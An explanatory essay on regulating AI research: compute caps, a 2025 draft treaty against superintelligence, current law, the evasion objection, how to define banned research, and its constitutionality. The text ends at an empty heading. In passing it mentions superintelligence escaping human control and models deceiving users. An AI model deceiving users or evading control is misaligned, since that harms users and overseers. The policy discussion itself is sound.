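# Can governments regulate AI research, and would the rules be evaded?

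## What would it mean to regulate AI research?

Regulating AI research means putting legal limits on the search for new ways to build AI systems. Most AI law instead covers the products that companies sell and the models inside them. A smaller set of proposals would supervise or ban some of the research itself. Their proponents mostly fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, could escape human control. Critics often raise the evasion objection, which is that the rules would fail because researchers would hide or move and states would continue the work in military programmes.

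AI research produces methods. Development applies those methods to make a particular model, mainly by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Release makes the model available to others, and use, which engineers call inference, means running it. For example, Google researchers published a neural network design called the transformer in 2017, and nearly every large language model since then has used it. A law on products would cover a chatbot that uses the transformer, and a law on development would cover the chatbot's training, but only a law on research could have covered the paper that introduced the design.

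Research and training are harder to separate inside a laboratory. Researchers test a new method by training models with it, often small ones, so a rule about training also affects research, whether or not its drafters intended that.

### The inputs to AI progress

Better models come from compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Algorithms are the methods, from the design of the network to the procedure that trains it. Data is what the model learns from. Much of the skill in working with data lies in selecting or generating it, so in practice this work overlaps with work on algorithms.

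Relatively few people develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models. They raised this to an estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, to allow for firms like Anthropic and xAI that give too little detail to count. The number of people critical to frontier AI is probably in the hundreds. These numbers are rough, and anyone designing a ban would have to consider many more people, since tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

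Compute is the easiest of the four to govern. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. Research methods have no such bottleneck, which is an argument for capping compute and leaving research alone.

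Scher and colleagues argue that dangerous systems could eventually be trained with less compute than the cap allows. They rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10²⁴ FLOP now and that the law bans training runs of that size. If the trend continues, the same system would need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP next year and 10²² a little over four years from now.

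Sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, fit in two servers and can perform roughly 10²² operations in a week at full speed. They would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴. If the computation required fell from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations over about four years, the same two servers would go from nearly useless for this purpose to sufficient, without any change in the hardware or the law. A government could keep lowering the cap, but eventually it would be policing ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Part of the case for restricting research is therefore that it could avoid this more intrusive policing.

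Progress can also come in jumps that an average hides. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump might come with little warning. An approach other than today's neural networks could also succeed with far less compute, and a cap designed around large data centres would then barely restrict it.

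The threefold figure comes from years when researchers worked freely and had more chips to experiment on each year. A strict compute cap would presumably slow the search for methods too, so the trend may overstate how quickly better methods would erode the cap. The figure also doesn't show what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, which Scher and colleagues concede nobody knows. But the basic argument holds even if methods improve much more slowly. At half that pace (on a log scale), the cap would last eight years instead of four.

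### The instruments, from mild to severe

The mildest way for a government to steer research is to choose which projects to fund. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, reviewed ten powers that the US government held or could adapt from existing law as of March 2021, and judged research funding the most likely to be used for national security ends. The government gets little influence from a National Science Foundation grant but a great deal from a classified project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The law professor John McGinnis, who thought that regulation would fail, proposed in 2010 that government should fund safe AI research and leave the rest alone. But funding conditions bind only those who take the funds, and in semiconductors, for instance, the federal government pays for only 4 percent of US research and development.

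Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed in 2012 that universities use review boards to vet AI projects, as they already do for medical and social experiments on people. The boards would look for work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of earlier proposals, describes boards that could supervise research, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely, while encouraging safety research.

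Richard Posner, a US federal judge, had already suggested something stronger in 2004. He proposed that a federal board review scientific projects in dangerous areas, and that the law forbid any project the board found to pose an undue risk to human survival. In 2013 the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty along the same lines. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and member states would then have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it. Wilson also proposed ethical oversight bodies for researchers and a mechanism for overseeing scientific publications. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this was possibly the most detailed proposal at the time. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a reference entry on a web forum for AI safety, notes that several early advocates of regulating AI research were vague about the details.

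A government can also require developers to register their plans, so that it knows what is coming. In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry. Two and a half years before the order, Fischer and colleagues had found it "difficult to imagine" why or how the government would apply that Act to AI, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of which powers governments will use.

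Pre-publication review is meant to limit the spread of research results. Researchers send a draft to a government body, which can recommend cuts or ask them to hold the paper back. US agencies have run voluntary schemes like this in cryptography, and an advisory board has done similar work in biology. Fischer and colleagues expected few AI researchers to take part, since the field is large and researchers post their findings online almost at once. Review can also only keep a method from other people, since the laboratory that found it still has it.

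Licensing requires permission before the work starts or before knowledge is shared. The "deemed export" rule in US export law is already a form of licensing. An American company or university must get a licence before it shares certain controlled technologies with a foreign national, even one who works in the same building.

Secrecy orders are harsher. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or two years in prison. In 2020, 5,915 such orders were in effect, only 21 of them on private inventors. But the power applies only when someone files for a patent, and it cannot undo the release of a paper that is already on the internet. The "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is broader. Under it, information about making nuclear weapons is classified from the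 moment it exists, whoever produces it. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar law for AI was very unlikely without a sharp rise in national security fears, partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

The strictest form of regulation is a ban. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for one in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which covered robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He saw no realistic alternative to relinquishment, which meant giving up the technologies that are too dangerous and, with them, the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rejected such a broad ban but accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous parts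 of a technology while general work on it continues.

Sotala and Yampolskiy took a position between the two ends of this range. They supported regulation in general because they thought an arms race over AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. But they did not consider relinquishment viable, since they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had permanently given up. Sotala worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. A decade later, researchers at the institute wrote the most complete proposal so far for stopping a large part of AI research.

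### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues published their proposal in November 2025 as an annotated treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the system from day to day. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI) until people know how to build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. They define ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build ASI.

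The limits on training and on chips are numerical.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
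| Holding AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a low threshold that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones at that scale unless the technical body granted an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. The drafters chose the threshold partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

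In the middle band, the rule on training would also restrict research. A developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only techniques on an official whitelist, so a new idea could not be tried at that scale until the technical body had listed it.

The chip provisions make the rest enforceable. Within 120 days, each state would find every cluster above the sixteen-chip threshold, move it into declared facilities and hand over a register with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. These rules cover chips already sold as well as new ones, because the risk of evasion depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system, not their share of all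 chips.

Article VIII deals with research directly. Its main target is any improvement in training methods that would bring general-purpose systems significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute they need. It also covers ways of spreading training over many unmonitored sites, training methods that stay below the thresholds, and advances in AI chip manufacturing and design. Chip research is relevant because a more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find.

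The draft divides this restricted research into two kinds, controlled and prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review by a Research Controls division within the technical body. They could neither do nor allow prohibited research. The draft leaves the division to decide which topics belong in each category. The division could also reclassify topics later, and the head of the technical body could make urgent changes immediately, which would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them. Since the council works by consensus, the United States and China would each have a veto.

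The ban would cover funding, hosting, teaching and publishing the research as well as doing it. It is meant to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, where each government might otherwise claim that the offence happened elsewhere. Each state would also set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports from people who find a restricted result by accident. There would also be international checks, such as auditors placed inside some organisations and interviews with researchers.

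Much research would stay legal under the draft, which even encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, so long as it does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, but accept that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within it. That seems an understatement, because the work of most research staff at a frontier AI company could fairly be described as making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The drafters also accept that no government is ready to sign such a text, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

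### What the law covers now

Existing AI law is far from this. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two exclusions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes military systems. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If a laboratory in Paris discovers how to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the discovery itself creates no duties under the Act, and it may bring the laboratory's next model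 below the threshold.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This last duty comes closest to regulating research, because laboratories use unreleased models in their own work, but it only requires reporting. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of frontier models, and the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted academic research at universities.

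China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. China's measures on the ethics of science and technology, which took effect in December 2023, are closer to a research rule. They require organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to set up a review committee. For some kinds of project, a second panel of experts must then check the committee's decision. These projects include the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety risks. This is fairly close to the boards Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind, although the list of projects includes neither superintelligence nor the compute needed to reach it.

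## Why do critics say the rules would be evaded?

Existing law leaves AI research almost entirely free, so hardly anyone has had a reason to evade it yet. Critics of stricter rules therefore argue from incentives and from experience with other technologies. *Accelerating AI*, a short law review essay by John McGinnis (2010), is still the clearest statement of the case. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, along with people who wanted to ban AI weapons. He expected powerful AI to arrive and thought a ban would not stop it. He thought computer hardware would probably match the human brain between 2025 and 2030 if chips kept improving at their usual rate, and he found it plausible that machines would go on to surpass human intelligence.

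His argument has five premises:

1. AI gives states a military advantage, so they will not give it up.
2. Checking a ban on AI research would be harder than checking a ban on nuclear weapons, because there are many routes to strong AI (AI with general human abilities) and the research "can be done in a garage".
3. Even a single country would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, because the work is cheap and pays well.
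4. Scientists cannot tell in advance which discoveries will move AI forward, so even those who want to obey may fail.
5. A country that stops alone gives rogue states more reason to continue.

McGinnis concludes that legal prohibitions "are certain to be ineffective" and that regulating AI research would mean "empowering the worst nations on earth". He limits the first claim to "current technology and current geopolitics", so it might not hold now.

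### How well the premises hold up

McGinnis supports the military premise with US examples. US forces had ten Predator drones in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007, and DARPA was spending billions of dollars on systems that needed ever more computing power. This shows that armed forces want AI, but a drone doesn't need general intelligence, and McGinnis says that computer-driven weapons need not lead to the kind of strong AI that could displace humanity. A state could in principle keep its drones and still agree not to pursue superintelligence, so the premise is a much stronger argument against a ban on all military AI than against a ban on the most dangerous research.

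Critics argue against a global treaty mainly by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. McGinnis thought that Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to make rogue states give up the bomb, and that international institutions could not verify a ban on making one. A bomb involves relatively few technologies, and building it takes a large infrastructure and resources that few groups besides states have. He noted that institutions no richer than colleges did AI research, and inferred that it would be even easier to hide. That was a fair description of the field in 2010, but frontier training now takes thousands of specialised chips, although much of the thinking and small-scale testing does not.

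Part of McGinnis's case about scientists responds to Joy's suggestion that scientists and engineers take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to do AI research that could lead to the displacement of humanity. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they didn't share Joy's predictions, that governments would not let their scientists keep the oath, and that industry would pay people to break it. A law is a much stronger measure than an oath because governments can fine or imprison people who break it. It also makes breaking the rules less profitable, because a company can't easily sell a product openly if making it was a crime. The money would still tempt people if they could sell the product in another country.

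McGinnis's point about unpredictable discoveries applies to a law as much as to an oath, because researchers can't foresee which results will matter, even under threat of prison. But this unpredictability would also hinder evaders. A small hidden group would have to guess which line of research to follow, without a large open field trying the alternatives and publishing what worked.

The last premise applies only to a country acting alone. It also depends on McGinnis's view that the United States is the power that keeps the peace and that advanced industrial nations are more trustworthy with AI than others. Someone could reject that view and still accept everything he says about enforcement.

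In a footnote, McGinnis observed that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that was very worried about dangerous AI, also considered relinquishment infeasible. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its researchers wrote the draft agreement of 2025. So at least one organisation that had always taken the danger seriously changed its mind about whether a ban was worth attempting.

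### Other versions of the objection

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes the views of the economist James Miller, who worried that states would break a treaty in secret. He accepted that every nation would be better off if all of them avoided an AI race. But each would know that the others could easily hide a programme and that the winner might gain an enormous advantage, and Miller argued that this could lead most nations to violate a treaty. He thought that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. He saw the same pattern among companies, where each developer reasons that if it doesn't take a risk, a competitor will.

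Miller's argument depends on how easily a state could keep its programme secret. A state that expects others to discover the programme early may prefer to comply, because cheating would bring retaliation and a renewed race. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that cutting-edge research usually requires major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt argued that there is no clear line between narrow AI, which does particular tasks, and general AI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought governments were unlikely to restrict something so loosely defined and so useful to the economy because of a speculative risk. It might take an "AGI Sputnik", a public achievement as startling as the first Soviet satellite, to change governments' minds. By then human-level AI might be so close that it would arrive before diplomats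 could finish a treaty. This argument is about whether rules would come in time, but the lack of a clear line also makes evasion easier, because a researcher can describe general work as narrow.

The sociologist James Hughes argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. He also rejected the abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. States gave up the weapons but kept peaceful biotechnology, including vaccine research, and he saw no similarly clear boundary in AI.

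Sotala and Yampolskiy also argued that AI developers may follow only the letter of the law if they see the rules as annoying hindrances and think the fears are overblown. Convincing governments might therefore not be enough, since the rules would also need support from the much larger group of people working in the field. This problem looks a little smaller since the summer of 2026, when thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up one's own project, but it suggests that the signers share the fear to some degree, and McGinnis expected many scientists not to share it at all.

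Despite these difficulties, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, both because they feared an arms race and because many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally. That record supports oversight better than prohibition, and they rejected relinquishment themselves. The danger of an arms race is a reason to try hard to regulate AI research, but it doesn't make success more likely.

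### The objection in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics say less about research in garages and more about competition with China. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that when the heads of several AI companies supported a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing ground to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Homeland Security News Wire article adds that "commercial rivals rarely hold back" even where scientific ones might.

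James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. In that scenario, he wrote, "We get social media, and Communist China gets 'humanity's last invention.'" An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and warned that "Technology doesn't wait." These arguments against falling behind are reasons not to stop alone, but they don't show that a shared restriction would fail.

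The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from August 2026, argues against a shared restriction on AI modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), on the grounds that the original didn't work. The treaty began with five recognised nuclear states, and four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since. The article attributes most of the restraint that did occur to American power and security guarantees. It also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools in the hope that somebody else would punish an attacker.

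Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only North Korea evaded the treaty, which it joined, cheated on and then left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The count of four therefore overstates evasion, and it doesn't show how many other states would have built weapons without the treaty and security guarantees.

The Free Beacon article ends with "Unilateral disarmament does not work", which is a different argument from the one about treaties. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, is about this switch between arguments. Whenever one speaker proposes a mutual agreement with China, the other replies that a unilateral pause would be suicidal. The first speaker tries to find out whether the worry is that China would refuse to sign or that it would sign and secretly cheat. Negotiators could test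 the first possibility by making an offer, but the second depends on monitoring.

The dialogue claims that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and the AI researcher David Krueger, who proposes conditional pauses first by companies, then by the United States and China, then by everyone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise explains why a unilateral slowdown wouldn't work, then discusses ways to verify a joint one. But critics do have a fair example of a unilateral proposal. The Washington Free Beacon cites a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The export ban might slow other countries too, but the bill doesn't depend on their agreement.

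Others doubt that the United States and China are in a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. Rendall and colleagues say that, judging by its public statements and behaviour, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. China's public statements would not reveal a secret programme, so they are limited evidence of its intentions. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

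Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a more careful version of the objection, though it disagrees with it. A pause might be feasible in principle, the objection goes, but there is little hope of sustaining it while the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". Even if both governments signed in good faith and complied for a while, fear could later lead either one to break the agreement, perhaps after a false report of cheating.

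### Four separate claims

Critics make four claims about how the rules could be evaded. Private researchers could hide their work, researchers and firms could move abroad, states could cheat on an agreement, and research could shift from civilian laboratories to the military. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

Whether researchers could hide banned work depends on how many chips, how much electricity and how many people it requires. The best evidence would be what the most important advances required, along with any record of how often colleagues report violations. Researchers' attitudes also matter. Reason's *Donald Trump Wants to Choke Chinese Tech Growth*, written in 2019 against export controls on AI, predicted that scientists who see a restriction as unjust "will subvert the efforts", and cited the American fight over cryptography. Critics need to show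 that hidden groups could make the advances the rule was meant to prevent, since one person secretly training a small model at home would prove little.

Critics say researchers and firms could avoid a country's rules by moving abroad, which usually breaks no law. Reason magazine borrowed the phrase "global innovation arbitrage" for this flow of money and people to more permissive countries. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so there may be many places to go, though the count doesn't show how many projects could reach the frontier. Those who moved would also need enough chips in the new country. The claim could be tested by tracking researchers and firms before and after a country tightened its rules, and comparing them with similar groups elsewhere. It is strong against a national ban but weakens as more countries adopt and enforce the same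 rule.

One concern is that governments would sign an agreement and then cheat. Records of compliance with earlier treaties would help in judging this risk, as would tests of whether inspectors could find a hidden programme before it succeeded. Evidence of leaders' beliefs would help too, because a government that thinks superintelligence would escape its control has less reason to build it secretly. Suspicion can fall on the United States as well as on other countries, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten was most concerned that an American military or intelligence agency would secretly defect from a pause.

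AI research could move to the military without breaking any rules. If a rule exempts defence, as the EU's AI Act does, a government can restrict universities and companies while its armed forces continue their research legally. Critics could support this claim with evidence that military budgets and hiring grow as civilian research shrinks. They would also need to know whether military laboratories could progress without civilian researchers, published methods and commercial chips. If not, restricting civilian research would slow military research too.

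The four claims don't all support one another. Private researchers can hide most easily if progress is cheap, but the fear that a great power will turn its military budget into a decisive lead makes more sense if progress is expensive. Both could be true, for instance if ideas are cheap but turning them into powerful systems is expensive. Still, evidence that anyone can do AI research on a small budget doesn't show that a secret state programme is more dangerous. If only states could afford the research, there would be much less reason to worry about private researchers.

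### How much evasion, and by whom?

A rule can be useful even if some people are certain to evade it. Some people evade taxes, for example, but governments still collect most of the money. A critic who argues that a rule would fail because some people would evade it has to say how much research would continue and how capable the people doing it would be.

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much research continues, as a rough calculation shows. On the trend Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given level of AI falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. If a restriction removed 90 percent of the research effort and progress slowed in proportion, the same fall would take about 42 years. Research often has diminishing returns, though, so the remaining tenth might achieve more than a tenth of the progress. If the pace followed the square root of the effort, the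 fall would take about 13 years. Nobody knows which relationship is right, and AI systems that do research could let a small group with enough chips do the work of a large one. Still, either result would be a long delay despite widespread evasion.

Delay is less reassuring if a single success could be fatal. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that one uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. This is the best reason to worry about small amounts of evasion, but it applies only if the evaders can build the dangerous system. The risk therefore depends heavily on who they are. A thousand scattered hobbyists might pose less risk than one state laboratory with a large stock of chips and a few dozen people with the right skills.

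If everyone else stopped, evaders could also slow down because they would have less work to learn from. McGinnis says that American restraint would increase a rogue state's incentive to develop AI, but leaves out this effect on its ability to do so. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind American AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models' outputs, published methods and proven ways of saving compute. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. However, the estimate concerns laboratories that compete openly, and the lead could shrink further if the United States kept its restrictions for many years.

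Enforcement strict enough to prevent almost all evasion might do more harm than the evasion would. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, opposed even a successful global moratorium, arguing that enforcing it would require a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Anyone who accepts this argument must choose between a rule that tolerates some evasion and no rule at all. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much evasion a rule could allow and still be safe.

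Better algorithms may also reduce the amount of compute needed over time, which Rendall and colleagues concede even though they want to avoid a race. A hidden group that was harmless in the first year of a ban could then be dangerous by the twentieth without adding chips or people. How soon would depend partly on how much the ban had slowed the search for better algorithms.

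## Can a law define the research it restricts, and would courts allow it?

A court can convict someone of doing banned AI research only if the law makes clear which research it bans. Lawmakers could define that research by the researcher's purpose, the method, the compute used or the result.

- **An interpretability method** shows which concepts a trained model is representing internally. Researchers mostly want it for safety, for instance to check whether a model is deceiving its users.
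- **A more efficient training algorithm** produces an equally good model with a third of the compute. It saves money and electricity, but it also lets people train stronger models without exceeding a compute cap.
- **A technique for distributed training** lets distant data centres train one model together by cutting the amount of data they have to exchange. Universities could use it to pool their machines, and a developer could use it to spread a large training run over sites that inspectors don't monitor.

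The draft agreement of 2025 is aimed at work like the last two and would presumably leave most interpretability research alone.

### Four ways to draw the line

| Definition | Interpretability method | Efficient training algorithm | Distributed training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Allowed as safety work | Allowed if meant to save money | Allowed if meant to pool machines |
| Method | Allowed unless listed | Restricted, even for narrow uses | Restricted, even for harmless uses |
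| Compute | Restricted if the model studied is large | Allowed if the tests are small | Allowed if the tests are small |
| Result | Restricted if it leads to better models | Restricted | Allowed, since the model is no more capable |

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons rely heavily on purpose, because weapons makers usually have different aims from people who make pesticides or vaccines. In AI, an ordinary commercial aim can lead to the dangerous result. A company that wants a more helpful assistant for its customers is trying to make a general-purpose model more capable, which the draft agreement would stop. A ban on research "intended to create superintelligence" would not cover that company if it had no such intention, but it would cover an amateur who announced the goal and had no chance of reaching it.

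A list of methods is easier to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how inspectors could use software to read a laboratory's code and report any new training algorithm. But the same algorithm might train a chatbot or a model that reads X-rays, so banning it would also stop work on harmless narrow systems. Hospitals have trained models jointly without moving patient records between them, and a ban on distributed training would probably cover some research of that kind. A list also can't include a method that nobody has thought of. For medium-sized training runs, the draft's whitelist addresses this by forbidding every unlisted method, but that also delays harmless new ones.

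Compute is the clearest test, since a laboratory can count operations, but it misses a lot of important research. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement would start to monitor training runs. An interpretability researcher who observes a model with 100 billion parameters as it processes 10 billion fragments of text would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations. A strict limit on compute for experiments could therefore stop the interpretability project but allow someone to invent a new training algorithm.

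A ban on research that improves general capability would most directly target what the drafters fear. But as McGinnis pointed out, researchers often can't predict which work will bring an improvement, and a gain in a small test may disappear in a large model. Such a ban would also miss research on distributed training, which doesn't make a model more capable and may even waste some compute.

Scher and colleagues deal with this last problem by also restricting research that would endanger verification. Their descriptions are vague, though, and the technical body would still have to choose the topics. Scher's later paper, the main 2026 study of how to verify a research ban, lists 28 possible mechanisms but treats the question of which research to ban as out of scope. Without an answer, it is hard to estimate how often inspectors would accuse innocent people or miss guilty ones.

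A usable law would probably combine these definitions. It could ban a short list of methods when researchers apply them to general-purpose models, and require reports on a wider group of projects. A new algorithm for training language models would then be illegal, while a similar one for X-rays would only need a report. The law would still miss a completely new approach until someone amended the list. Lawyers would also argue about borderline cases, as they do in tax law, but that alone wouldn't make the law useless.

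### Safety research that also improves AI

Much safety research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A developer who can control a model better can usually also make it more useful. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model by rewarding answers that the second rates highly.

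Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version of this method in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with human feedback to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the present competition.

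A law based on purpose would have allowed the 2017 research, while a law based on results might have banned it if anyone had foreseen them. Yet the method helped with safety. OpenAI's smaller model followed instructions better, and models trained this way gave somewhat fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. Interpretability research may turn out similarly, because an engineer who can see why a model makes a mistake has a better chance of fixing it.

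An exemption for safety research would therefore let some capability research through, and companies would have an obvious reason to relabel their projects as safety research. Leaving out the exemption could be worse. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have built a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so a ban that stopped alignment research would delay its own removal. Most alignment research probably belongs in the draft's category of controlled research, which scientists may continue under monitoring.

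### Stopping publication in advance

Even a law with a well-drafted definition would face a challenge in American courts, especially if it banned publication. The First Amendment protects scientific papers as well as political speech. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that stops someone from publishing rather than penalizing them afterwards. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that for the government to block publication, it would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Judges have often used his wording as the test since.

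Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply that test to a scheme for classifying AI research as secret. They conclude that using the scheme to block publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

The government would struggle to show that a paper on efficient training meets Stewart's test. Somebody would have to read the paper, obtain enough chips and train a dangerous model before the harm occurred, and that might take years. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, while nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when they wrote. A serious AI disaster might change a judge's mind, but the government would still have to connect the danger to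 the particular paper.

Licensing has a better chance of being upheld. Courts have accepted some systems that require permission before speech, provided that the standards are clear, officials decide quickly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for releasing AI models could meet these conditions. A body that could reclassify research topics whenever it saw a new danger would have more trouble meeting them, because researchers could not know its standards in advance. The draft's vagueness makes it flexible but also harder to defend in court.

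Mark and Scher cite one case that helps the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But a ban on teaching an AI method to anyone would restrict far more speech than that law, which covered help given to listed organisations.

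### Is computer code speech?

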